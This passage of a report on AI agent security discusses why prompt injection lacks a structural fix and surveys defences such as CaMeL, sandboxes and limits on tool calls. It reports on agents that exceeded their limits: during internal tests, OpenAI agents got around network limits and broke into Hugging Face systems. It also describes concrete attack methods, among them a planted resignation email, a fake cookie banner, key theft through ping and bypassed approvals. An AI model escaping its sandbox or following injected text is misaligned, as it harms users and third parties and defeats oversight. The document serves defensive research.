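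An image library is a sensible place to start because it reads files that may come from an attacker. Wallach says hand-written parsers, which interpret incoming data, are arguably the source of 80% of published vulnerabilities in C and C++ software. Chrome's developers have also replaced their parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON data with memory-safe ones.

Much larger ports have become possible too. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to 800,000 lines of Rust, which would not have been practical before it had agents to do the work. The port did not change Copilot's exposure to prompt injection. ITPro's *'1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code'* reports that Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt advertised a job with the aim of eliminating all the company's C and C++ by 2030.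 After a backlash on social media, a senior Microsoft engineer said the company had no plans to rewrite Windows with AI.

Rebert suggests in his slides that the industry's move to memory safety might take until 2060 at the present pace, or until 2035 if AI makes the work 10 to 100 times faster. He puts a question mark after both dates.

Translating a program into Rust does not always make it safer. In an example from Wallach's talk, an older automatic tool turned a three-line C program into a page of Rust marked unsafe throughout. Google's Gemini model did better, translating the login program into safe, simple Rust. But a maker also needs evidence that the new program does what the old one did, and Wallach considers this harder than the translation. Old code often lacks good tests, so the code itself is the only full description of what it should do.

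DARPA has funded six teams since June 2025 to automate the translation of C to Rust. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's work for the programme on testing whether two versions are equivalent. IFP, a think tank that wants to port 100 million lines of critical code, argues that reviewing a translation now takes people longer than producing it. Mathematical proof could reduce the work of reviewing. Runtime Verification, which specialises in such proofs, has rewritten a piece of Linux code in Rust and used the proof language Lean to check that the new version is safe for every possible input, whereas fuzzing can test only a sample of inputs.

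### Four conditions for removing a class

Four conditions made the memory-safety campaign possible.

1. **The class has an exact definition.** A write either stays inside its buffer or it doesn't, whatever the programmer or the user intended. The public catalogue of software weaknesses lists the class as CWE-119, and CISA and the FBI cite that entry.
2. **A construction removes the cause.** Wallach lists twelve earlier remedies, including training, fuzzing and sandboxing (running risky code in isolation). They made memory flaws rarer or harder to exploit, but programmers could still create new ones. In Rust they can't, outside the unsafe blocks.
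3. **The cost is bearable.** Few makers could pay for a complete rewrite, but many can afford to write new code in a safe language. This was enough on Android only because the flaws in old code became fewer with age.
4. **An outsider can check that the maker used the construction.** An auditor with access to the source code can see which language each part uses and search for the word "unsafe". The auditor doesn't have to find any flaws, or trust the maker's count of them.

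The fourth condition matters most to a regulator. CISA and the FBI could object to new product lines in C because an auditor can check which language a product is written in before anyone attacks it. The check requires the source code, though, which most makers of commercial software keep private.

SQL injection met the same conditions earlier. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by building a command around whatever name a visitor types. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can end the name early and add to the command, perhaps to list every customer. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. What the command does is already fixed, so the database treats anything the visitor types as a name to look up, even if it looks like SQL.

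The same catalogue precisely defines this class as CWE-89, and parameterised queries remove its cause. They take little effort to adopt because common database software already supports them, and CISA and the FBI also recommend libraries that write them automatically. An auditor can search the source code for commands that the program assembles from users' input. This fix also has exceptions. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table name, so a program that lets users choose a table needs another safeguard, such as a fixed list of permitted names.

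Makers may not act even when the conditions are met. CISA and the FBI still had to put SQL injection on their list of bad practices in 2025, long after the remedy had become routine. But they could at least tell makers exactly how to fix it, whereas nobody has yet found the equivalent of a placeholder for text that goes into a language model.

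## Prompt injection as a known attack class without a fix

Prompt injection is an unsolved attack class, meaning that it is publicly known, it works in practice, and no existing measure removes its cause. This definition excludes unpublished attacks, which can surprise even a careful maker. It also excludes memory errors, which still do damage, because a maker can remove their cause by using a memory-safe language. Several measures make prompt injections succeed less often, and someone may still find a way to build agents that aren't vulnerable to them.

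### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025 David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that prompt injection may stay unsolved. The argument has four steps.

1. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far.
2. It therefore has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.
3. Without that boundary, developers have nothing like the parameterised query that solved SQL injection.
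4. Makers can therefore make injections rarer or less harmful, but they can't remove the risk.

Although models only predict tokens, they can learn from examples to treat a stranger's email as material to read rather than instructions to follow, and today's models do ignore most injections. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection* overstated the problem in reporting that models "cannot distinguish between different inputs".

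David C claims only that current models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data, whereas a database does. A model may treat an email as instructions to follow rather than material to read, and an attacker can search for wording that makes this more likely. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, made the same point in June 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

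Agents differ from parameterised queries in another way, which David C doesn't mention. The programmer decides what a parameterised query does before the visitor's input arrives, whereas an agent's user often wants the input to affect what the agent does next. The office manager might ask the mail assistant to pay an invoice into the account printed on it, and a stranger could steal the money by printing a false account number, without writing any instruction. Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop this attack, which Kim and colleagues list separately as malicious data injection.

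David C writes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection as they have SQL injection. He can't be certain because his premises describe current models and don't rule out a different kind. Either way, he advises makers to treat injection as a residual risk, one that remains after all the chosen protections are in place, and to consider not using an LLM where a system can't tolerate that risk. He also warns against products that claim to "stop" injection, and against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

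### Whether training or a new architecture could create a boundary

Training might teach a model the boundary that its architecture lacks. OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red that attacks its other models by sending an injection, observing the response and trying again. OpenAI uses these attacks to train the models it sells, and reports a sixfold drop in failures for GPT-5.6 Sol on its hardest benchmark of direct injections.

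Indirect injections, the kind the mail assistant faces, are harder to train away. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests, GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time, but indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the next model as significantly more robust than Sol. Training has made injections less likely to work, but a boundary like a database's would reduce their success rate to zero.

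Training a model to resist injections can also look much more effective than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way. A standard set of attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while new attacks found by a search program succeeded 96% of the time. Against StruQ, an earlier defence of the same kind, their attacks worked in every case they tried, mostly by imitating the standing instructions that a maker writes.

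These failures don't prove that OpenAI's training will fail too. MetaSecAlign and StruQ were trained on attacks prepared in advance, while OpenAI's method is closer to training against attacks that keep improving. Nasr and colleagues note that this second approach worked better in image recognition, although it protected only against the kinds of attack used in training.

A new architecture might offer stronger protection. David C points out that some processors tag memory by its purpose and enforce the separation. In a model, each token could in principle carry a similar tag identifying who wrote it. The sender of an email couldn't forge this tag, so an attacker could no longer pass off a message as the developer's instructions. But the model would still have to learn how much influence to give text with each tag, and what it learned could fail on an unfamiliar attack.

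### Why makers can't yet eliminate the class

Prompt injection currently fails all four conditions that allowed makers to eliminate memory errors from new code.

Prompt injection has no exact definition that a machine could check, because whether a sentence is an injection depends on what the user wanted. Suppose an email says "Please forward this contract to our accountant." This is an ordinary request if the office manager has asked the assistant to deal with the email. If the manager only asked for a summary of the inbox, an assistant that forwards the contract has followed an instruction it should only have summarized.

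No way of building the system removes the cause either. David C lists three approaches researchers are pursuing, which are detecting injections, training models to prioritize the real instructions, and marking which text is data. All three try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself lacks. They are closer to fuzzing or sandboxing than to Rust, because an attacker can still find an injection that works.

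Nobody can estimate the cost of a fix for prompt injection, because no fix exists. A maker could avoid the problem today by keeping strangers' text away from the agent or by removing its tools, but a mail assistant that can't read strangers' emails, or can't act on them, would be of little use. Google's gradual method on Android wouldn't work for agents, because it relied on making only the new code safe, and in an agent the same model processes everything.

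Finally, an outside auditor cannot tell from a model's code or weights whether it will resist injections. The auditor has to attack the agent and count how often the attacks work.

### What happened when researchers adapted their attacks

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants, and it depends heavily on who is attacking. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including MetaSecAlign. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. The 14 researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out.

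Most of the attacks ran in an automated loop in which a program proposed an injection, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. In one version, a language model suggested changes and the program kept the most promising variants. In another, the attacking model learned from its successes through reinforcement learning. The table shows results for the defences based on wording, screening or a hidden test.

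| Defence | How it should work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens text for injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens text for injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and flags tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how MELON works |

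With a standard set of attacks, the rate for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had been as low as 1%.

Screening is difficult because a successful injection can read like ordinary office correspondence. One told the agent that a new company policy required it to log every calendar change by deleting a temporary tracking file. A filter strict enough to catch that message would also block many legitimate ones.

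Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, and at least one participant succeeded in every case. Participants found 265 working attacks against Spotlighting alone. A maker that tests only with automated tools can therefore miss attacks that people would find.

The study has limits. Two of the 12 defences mainly target jailbreaks, and the results aren't comparable across defences because the researchers didn't test them all the same way. They also gave the attackers large computing budgets to find out whether each defence could be broken, however much work it took. All 12 defences try to stop the model from being fooled or to detect when it has been, so the results don't apply to ordinary code that limits what a fooled agent can do.

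### Success rates in 2026

Makers have since begun to publish tests with stronger attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, has some of the most detailed results. Anthropic has already replaced this model, announcing its successor in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, worked with the UK's AI Security Institute, NIST's AI testing centre (now CAISI) and model developers to build a benchmark from entries to its public contests. It selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models and replayed them in 37 scenarios. The chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for its Claude Opus 5. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

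These numbers are useful for comparing models, but they reflect old attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also had Gray Swan test its models with Shade, an automated attacker that learns from experience. The table gives results for models that reason before answering. "Probes" are an extra safeguard that checks incoming text for injections before the model acts on it, and "auto mode" adds a check on the agent's actions.

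| Model | Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Coding, Shade | 200 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Coding, stronger Shade, with probes | 200 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding, stronger Shade, with probes | 200 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
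| Fable 5.1 | Operating a computer screen, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1 | Browser, replayed attacks | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Fable 5.1 | Browser, replayed attacks, with auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The two rows for Opus 5 without probes matter most for anyone who wants to set a limit on attack success rates. Both rows used the same model and the same 40 scenarios, but Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate rose from under 3% to over 90%. A maker that had tested only against the weaker attacker could have truthfully advertised the lower figure.

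Anthropic considers the stronger test much harsher than real conditions. Shade practised on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are good reasons not to read 90.93% as the risk to a typical customer. But the test was lenient in one respect, because Gray Swan trained the original Shade on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged. An attacker who could practise on the newest model might do better.

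The tests also revealed a weakness that a test of the model alone would have missed. When a request triggers Anthropic's filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests, the product passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests. All the successful attacks came through the older model, with none in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic had added the filter to prevent misuse by customers, but in this test it made the product easier for outsiders to hijack.

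### Why a low rate isn't enough

If an injection succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

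Making the agent ten times more resistant doesn't help if the attacker sends ten times as many emails, and emails cost almost nothing.

Real attempts are not independent, though, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If every attempt on Opus 5 in the weaker coding test had carried the same 2.68% risk, 200 attempts would have broken each scenario with probability 99.6%. Practically all 40 scenarios would have been broken, but only 27 were. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that when it operated a computer screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

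The simple formula can therefore overstate the risk from repeated attempts. An average rate of 1% could mean that every task fails once in a hundred attempts, or that one task in a hundred fails every time. In the second case, repeating an attack on the same task adds no risk, but an attacker who finds the weak task needs only one attempt.

Treating attempts as independent also ignores that an attacker who revises a failed injection, as Shade and the contest participants did, has a better chance the next time. But repeated attempts also give a maker more chances to detect the attack. David C expects most attackers to need several tries and suggests watching for failed tool calls, so a maker might notice an attack before it succeeds.

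The scale of a product matters even more. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If 100,000 mail assistants read an injection that works 1% of the time, it will succeed 1,000 times on average. The actual number could be far from that because the assistants all run the same model, so an injection might fail almost everywhere or work almost everywhere. A single customer might reasonably accept a 1% risk, but the maker has to consider the risk across all its customers.

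### What makers concede

In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that users were already sharing working injections against OpenAI's new Atlas browser. One used buttons that secretly copied text to the user's clipboard. OpenAI's security chief pointed to protections such as a mode in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attack that the company's own automated attacker had found. The attacker could test each injection on a simulated copy of the browser agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the text. It planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the letter. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent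 against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". Nolan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that this raised the question of whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web. Anthropic concedes the point less directly, writing in its system card that any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed.

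OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which people also haven't eliminated. It is reasonable to expect prompt injection to persist too, but the comparison understates how much control an agent's maker has. Unlike the people scammers target, an agent can be redesigned, and its maker decides what it can read and what it can do without asking.

OpenAI also advises Atlas users to stay logged out where possible, check each confirmation request carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. This advice is sensible, but it closely resembles the hardening guides that CISA criticised, and users who follow it lose some of the convenience for which they chose an agent.

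### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most of the public evidence comes from researchers. CyberScoop reports that researchers planted instructions in proposed code changes on GitHub, and coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic treated them as legitimate. Some of the agents needed human approval for major tasks, but a one-line prompt could bypass this. The flaws were in real products, but the research doesn't show that criminals have exploited them.

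There is less evidence of malicious use, and not enough to estimate how often injections harm people. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that attackers have used injections to uncover the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot. Kim and colleagues list incidents involving private code repositories, forwarded emails and personal bank accounts, but don't separate crimes from researchers' demonstrations. OpenAI says it looks for attacks across its products and uses the techniques it observes in its own testing, but it doesn't say how many attacks it has found.

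The small number of known cases could mean that criminals still find other methods easier, or that makers' defences stop most casual attempts. It could also mean that victims don't notice the attack, like the office manager who received a correct list of invoices.

The history of SQL injection suggests that the damage from prompt injection may come later. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but David C puts its peak at around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few were protected. The Record names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. David C expects a similar wave if makers embed generative AI in most applications without designing them with prompt injection in mind. Website owners could end the earlier wave by adopting parameterised queries. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, so makers of agents would have to limit what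 a successful injection can do.

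## Designs that limit the damage when the model is fooled

A harmful tool call from a hijacked model has no effect until ordinary code runs it, and that code can block it. A limit enforced this way is a deterministic control. It holds whatever the model outputs, so an attacker can't get past it with more persuasive wording.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several American universities, argues that makers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A reference monitor, which is code that sits between the model and its tools, would check every action against a written policy. The user, an administrator or the developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can expand what it allows. The researchers also support making models more robust, but they don't want security to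 depend on it.

In all eleven real attacks on agents examined, data reached a place it should not have. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running "ping", which looks up another computer's address and then tests whether that computer responds. A planted instruction made the agent read secret keys and hide them in the address lookup, which delivered them to the attacker's server. The approval check itself worked, but its list of harmless commands wrongly included ping.

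### Lowering the agent's rights when it reads a stranger's text

One strict policy lowers the agent's rights to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. In the mailbox example, the stranger can only send the office manager an email. Once the mail assistant had opened the stranger's message, the code would block it from searching for or forwarding the bank correspondence, so the theft would fail.

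The assistant also couldn't forward a real invoice for the manager until it had restarted without the stranger's message. The platform also has to identify who wrote each piece of text. A browser can usually determine which web address a script came from, but a shared document can have many authors.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes the more flexible principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. This includes delayed harm, such as a data leak through a link in the agent's answer.

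Meta published a rule of thumb along these lines in October 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should have human supervision or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers deletions and payments. The mail assistant has all three properties, and its maker could remove the third by letting it read and summarise mail but not send it.

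The rule still allows an agent that holds no private data to read web pages and write public software, and such an agent could add a backdoor by following instructions on a web page. The rule is therefore more useful for identifying dangerous combinations than for proving that the remaining ones are safe.

### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Many useful tasks need all three properties, so researchers have looked for ways to split them between models. In the dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as VAR1. The privileged model can then have the code email the contents of VAR1 to someone without reading them itself.

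Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this design as one of six patterns. The table shows what each leaves open.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Get the wrong action on the list chosen, if the attacker's text is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
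| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only, for example, yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only by name | Put false or secret content into the text behind the name |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Change the data the program handles |
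| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Plant instructions in the data the system retrieves |

A fixed plan would prevent the theft from the mailbox. The manager asked which invoices were due, so the plan would be to search for invoices, extract the amounts and dates, and display a list. The stranger's message could put a false invoice on that list, but it couldn't add a step that sends email.

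Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little by planning ahead, because untrusted text should rarely decide which actions it takes. In a harder case, also from their paper, a user tells the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan must then include searching the user's mail and replying to the sender, and those two actions are enough to steal data. A hidden passage in the email could make the assistant look up extra information and encode it in the reply in invisible characters.

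### One task through CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses part of this weakness by tracking where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains how CaMeL works and extends it. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a workplace chat channel and tell him the meeting is at 3pm.

1. The planner, which has received only this request, writes a three-line program. The first line reads the channel, the second has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and the third sends the message.
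2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the first line and labels the messages untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an email address. The address inherits the untrusted label.
4. Before sending, the code applies a rule that a direct message may go only to a trusted recipient. The address has the wrong label, so the code blocks the message.

An attacker could post a message in the channel telling the agent to forward the whole channel, but this would have no effect, because the planner never reads the message and the program has no line that forwards the channel. If the attacker instead posted a false address for Bob, the program would use it, but the rule in the fourth step would stop the attack.

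Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the program against this rule before any of it runs, then prompts the planner for a better program. CaMeL itself checks its rules at each tool call. One rule blocks a password change unless the new password comes from a trusted source, such as the user's request. CaMeL also records who may read each value, so a rule can stop a private calendar entry from going to someone outside the meeting.

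The label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct, so the rule would block the message even if Bob had posted the address himself. For the same reason, a label cannot be used to distinguish a false account number on an invoice from a real one. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that forbids payments when untrusted text supplied the recipient or the amount. This rule would stop the fraud, but it would also block every legitimate payment to a new supplier until someone confirmed the account number. Many firms would probably accept that extra step for payments, but not for every message to a colleague.

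Labels also spread, because nobody can yet tell which source shaped which part of a model's output. When a model combines text from several sources, the system has to give the output all of their labels. After a few steps, almost everything may count as untrusted. *Kairos* (2026) identifies this over-tainting as a common result of passing labels through the planner.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes its actions as a program in Scala. The compiler rejects any program that could pass secret data to something that can send it out. Secrets stay in a container that the agent's main model can't open, although a separate trusted model can process them and the user can read the result. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret appeared in the agent's output. Without the container, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in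 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

Odersky and colleagues built that test around the one property their system guarantees. When they ran the system on a general benchmark, one injection got through. They also say the compiler can't prevent wrong answers, secrets leaked through a program's timing, or harm done by outside programs that the agent starts.

### What the protection costs

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools while some of the data contains injections. It records how many of the user's tasks the agent completes (utility) and how often the attacker achieves their goal.

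CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). Others have found a much larger drop. In tests for *AgentSys* (2026) with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack but had less than half the undefended agent's utility. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on Claude Haiku 4.5 without any attacks, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks. In 22 of the others, the program didn't do what the user wanted, and in at least 17, the rules blocked a legitimate task.

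The planner has to write a correct program before reading any of the data, which is hard for a weak model. Nikolaou and colleagues expect stronger planners to fail less often, and models on sale in late 2026 are far stronger than either of these two. But better planning won't help where a rule forbids what the user asked for.

Simpler controls did well on the same benchmark. The table shows results with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The last row, included for comparison, is a screening model rather than a deterministic control.

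| Defence | How it works | Attack success with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Code checks each tool call against rules | 1.0% | 79.4%, 76.3% |
| Tool filter | A model picks the tools the task needs, and the rest are off | 6.5% | 67.1%, 69.7% |
| Injection detector | A separate model screens text for injections | 7.9% | 67.1%, 42.1% |

The Progent figures come from *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, and the other two come from *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026). Progent had cut attack success from 39.9%.

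The tool filter is the least demanding of the three. It chooses the tools from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything else. It would have stopped the theft from the mailbox, because answering a question about invoices doesn't require sending email. An attacker who adapted to the filter might succeed more than 6.5% of the time, but only with tools that the task already needed.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that simulates a completely hijacked model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly. In 14 cases the attack used the same type of action as the user's real task, so a limit on types of action couldn't block the attack without also blocking the task. The same problem would have arisen if the manager had asked the assistant to forward the invoices to an accountant, because sending would have been switched on.

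AgentDojo also makes defences look better than they are, because its tasks are fairly predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) presents a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. On that benchmark, GPT-4o agents completed far fewer tasks with any of the tested defences than without one. Attack success rates against the defended agents were very low, but mostly because the defences blocked too many actions, legitimate or not.

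### Agents that operate a screen

CaMeL's rules depend on tools whose effects are clear from their inputs. A rule can restrict who receives an email because the email tool has a field for the recipient. An agent that operates a computer through its screen mostly outputs clicks at coordinates, and the same click could log in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is displayed.

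Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the CaMeL design to computer use. Their planner can't look at the screen, so it writes a program in advance to handle whatever might appear there. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

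An attacker can't add new actions to such a program but can choose among its branches. Websites often show cookie banners, so the planner includes a step that closes them. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. They also tested two further checks (comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model) and bypassed both.

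### Sandboxes, outgoing traffic and credentials

These designs control which tool calls the agent makes. Makers can also limit what a call can reach, which may help more for agents that run commands. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested 117 disguised dangerous commands against increasingly strict protection.

| Protection | Commands that got through |
|---|---|
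| None | 98.3% |
| Code that compares the command's text with rules | 43.6% |
| The full set of checks on commands and approvals | 30.8% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

An attacker can write the path to a protected file in many ways, and a check of the text will miss some of them. With a sandbox, the operating system works out which file the path leads to before it allows access. But Jing's protected system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, mainly because the checks and the sandbox allowed the agent to write in different places.

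The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 (7.6%) had an effect. One of them revealed that the sandbox blocked deletions outside the agent's workspace on the same drive but allowed them on another drive, a flaw the simulation had missed.

Outgoing traffic needs a limit, ideally a short list of permitted destinations. The limit has to cover every route, including images that load automatically, web searches, address lookups such as those made by ping, and services that can make requests on the agent's behalf. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident during OpenAI's internal tests, with some safeguards off and no outside attacker. OpenAI's agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to get around their network limits, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.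 The researchers conclude that the barrier had a gap, not that barriers are useless against capable models. That seems fair, but it also means a maker can't show that a sandbox works by listing the connections it blocks.

A list of permitted destinations can't stop data from leaving through one of them. The mail assistant, for example, has to reach the mail server, which will deliver to any address.

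Credentials are a third place to set limits. Many agents carry a fixed key that never expires and works for anyone who copies it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, recommends credentials that expire quickly, cover only the actions a task needs and work with only one service. Some can also be tied to a secret held by the agent, so a thief who copies the credential can't use it. The standards for this already exist, including OAuth 2.0, which many websites use to let one service act for a user on another. NIST (2026) finished its guidelines on protecting such credentials in September.

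There is less agreement on how to identify the agents themselves. In February 2026, NIST was still asking the public how organisations might do it, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The industry proposal in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) is to give each agent a unique, short-lived identity and check it at every critical operation.

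Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use an agent's stolen key. They don't protect against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent presents its own valid credential.

### Writing the rules

All these controls enforce whatever policy someone has written, and a policy for an agent is hard to write. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but the permissions an agent needs depend on what the user asks for next. Makers can have a model write a policy for each task, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody can then guarantee that the policy matches what the user meant.

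Some rules also depend on a judgement. To enforce "Never send sensitive data to outsiders", something must decide what is sensitive, and it is usually another model. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) shows how a simple cut-off fails. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of containing company secrets and another a 25% chance, and the monitor blocks anything at 50% or above. Both messages pass, so the agent may send out a text based on the two. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one message contains secrets is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. If they aren't, it could be as high as 70%.

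Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead calculate the highest risk consistent with all the estimates and compare it with the limit. Their method assumes that an attacker can't influence how often the classifier is wrong. That is a strong assumption when the text comes from a stranger, because adaptive attacks easily defeated the screening models that Nasr and colleagues tested.

### Human approval and its limits

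When a rule can't settle whether to allow an action, most designs leave the decision to the user. This works best for rare actions that the user can understand. Someone at a desk can read a draft email and check the recipient before it goes out, but few people can judge whether a long shell command is safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that checking an email is much harder through a voice assistant, and that even a careful reader won't notice data hidden in invisible characters.

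People also tire of being asked for approval. NIST warns of this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which criminals send a victim repeated login requests until the victim approves one to make them stop. Odersky and colleagues write that users tend to ignore confirmations in practice. The comparison is persuasive, but its evidence comes from logins, and good measurements of how often people approve an agent's harmful requests seem to be missing.

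Jing told three models to seek approval before any dangerous action. On legitimate tasks, Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28% of calls and DeepSeek's v4.1-flash in about 63%. An office worker who has to approve a third or more of an assistant's harmless steps will probably stop reading the requests.

In the same tests, Jing counted every request for approval as granted, as if the user approved everything, and 78% of the dangerous operations went ahead.

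Asking users for approval less often can make their approval more useful. A platform that tracks where data came from can ask only when untrusted text is about to affect an important action, such as a payment to an account number taken from an email. NIST mentions another option, in which the user approves a plan for the whole task once.

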